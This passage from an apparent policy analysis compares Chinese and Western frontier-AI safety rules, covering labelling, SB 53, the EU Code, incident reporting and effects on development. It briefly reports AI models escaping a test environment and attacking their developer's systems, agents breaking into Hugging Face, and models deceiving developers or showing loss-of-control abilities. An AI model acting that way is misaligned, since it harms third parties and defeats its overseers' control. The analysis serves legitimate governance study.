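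The framework also identifies a problem with enforcing China's binding labelling rules. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the labels or remove any marks built into the model. A platform can still check their uploads for signs of AI generation, but the files may not contain a label. Zhipu, a co-author of the framework, makes open-weight models itself.

The Chinese companies' measures go beyond published documents. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also escaped a test environment and attacked the company's own systems, which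 led MiniMax to strengthen them. No published Chinese rule appears to have required MiniMax to disclose this serious danger in its model.

### Regulation, competition or foreign pressure?

China's binding rules require none of these changes, so expected regulation explains them better than existing regulation does. In July 2026, policy analysts warned that new rules on open-weight models might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). A month later, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Companies that depend on open releases therefore had good reason to show that they could manage the risks themselves.

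Some official statements came too late to have caused Tencent's change. The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng announced plans for wider AI legislation only the day before Tencent launched Hy4. Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. These statements may affect the next models, but Tencent must have begun limiting Hy4's training data well before them. September's version 3.0 of TC260's Framework could have influenced the final tests.

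Competition gives Chinese companies a reason to publish system cards, because American rivals routinely do and foreign businesses may expect the same from a Chinese supplier. Keeping a powerful model closed can also be good business because customers have to pay for access, so Alibaba's decision to do so is weak evidence of concern about safety. But competition also encourages companies to take risks. Zhipu, which helped write one of the most careful Chinese documents on open weights, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

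Foreign pressure may have affected the form of the measures more than the decision to take them. According to Ma, DeepSeek has published a policy for managing "systemic risk", a term the EU AI Act also uses for the dangers of the most powerful models. The Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. The shared term hints at the Act's influence, although DeepSeek could have chosen it for other reasons. The SemiAnalysis study also brought bad publicity in October, but the companies' technical work probably began earlier.

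Chinese and Western developers were making similar promises long before this. In January 2025, Singer (2025) described a "surprising consensus" among leading AI developers in the two countries. The biggest change by late 2026 was in the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that safety evaluations commonly reveal high-risk capabilities in cyberattacks, dangerous knowledge and getting around safeguards. Companies had more reason to fear their own products, as MiniMax discovered, and to expect officials to step in soon. Together, these two reasons fit the timing better than foreign pressure alone.

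China also has more people who can study the danger. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's monthly count rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 by April 2026, and that Concordia AI now identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

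A paper count measures activity, and some of the increase may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. Comparing single months can also exaggerate or hide trends if one month was unusual. But the universities matter because their researchers can test open-weight models without a company's permission. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading models this way and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control, according to Thorbecke. Independent safety researchers, who work outside established institutions, have "basically no money", according to the writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes.

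### What SB 53 and the EU Code have produced

SB 53 turned the kind of safety promises that large developers had made voluntarily into legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) shows how much those promises varied in July 2025. Anthropic had committed to telling a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its ordinary ones. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to" share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses unmitigated risk.

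Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and other large developers published theirs. In the first public dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework called for extra safeguards in that case to stop the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

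SB 53 was useful in this dispute because it had made OpenAI's promises enforceable, so outsiders could accuse the company of a specific violation. The law's weakness was that OpenAI had written the promise and could argue for a narrow reading of it. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

The EU Code's results are harder to see. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but they send their Model Reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It does not appear to have fined any yet, and four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to use the power or is still gathering evidence.

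Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that companies' safety practices fell below the standard of the EU Code. They also complained that some "external" evaluators of models were not truly independent. No Chinese company was in the top three, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law required, including content labels and incident reporting. On some indicators, they found these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than their Western counterparts. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline for measuring that law's effects than as evidence of them.

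Incident reporting is the best example of this Chinese strength. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents involving frontier models. However, the Chinese rule covers damage to networks and data, so it probably would not apply to a model that deceived its developer without causing such damage. SB 53 covers some deception of this kind.

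The best-known Western disclosure is OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under both SB 53 and the EU Code, companies report to officials rather than the public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was required to report this case at all. Its public admission was therefore at least partly voluntary, though Hugging Face's own investigation would have made silence difficult.

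California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential, and its first anonymized summary is due in 2027. A low count could mean that developers had few incidents, that they missed some, or that SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly. A rising count could be good news if it meant companies had become better at noticing problems.

Hall (2026) points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Even perfect compliance by American companies would not stop Californians from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese developers' decisions about releasing weights affect how well Western rules work.

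### Effect on development

China's rules have not prevented rapid growth. According to China Daily, by June 2026 the country had more than 700 million generative AI users, 98 million more than six months earlier, and 10,740 companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields. A MiniMax employee told the newspaper that the policy environment encouraged technical progress, but an employee of a regulated company is unlikely to criticize the regulator in a state newspaper.

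Growth does not prove that the rules imposed little burden. Filing can delay a chatbot by two to five months, and a start-up that gave up during the process would not appear in these figures. China's exemption for research probably helped, since developers could keep improving their models while they waited for approval.

There is little sign that the Western rules on frontier models have slowed development either. American companies have continued to release powerful models since SB 53 took effect, and writing the framework the law requires costs far less than training a model. European law has delayed some products. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed regulatory uncertainty, but the problem was mainly data protection law.

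Most of the difference between American and Chinese AI comes from factors other than safety rules. American developers have better access to advanced chips and have raised much more private money, while Chinese developers have relied more on efficient training and open releases.
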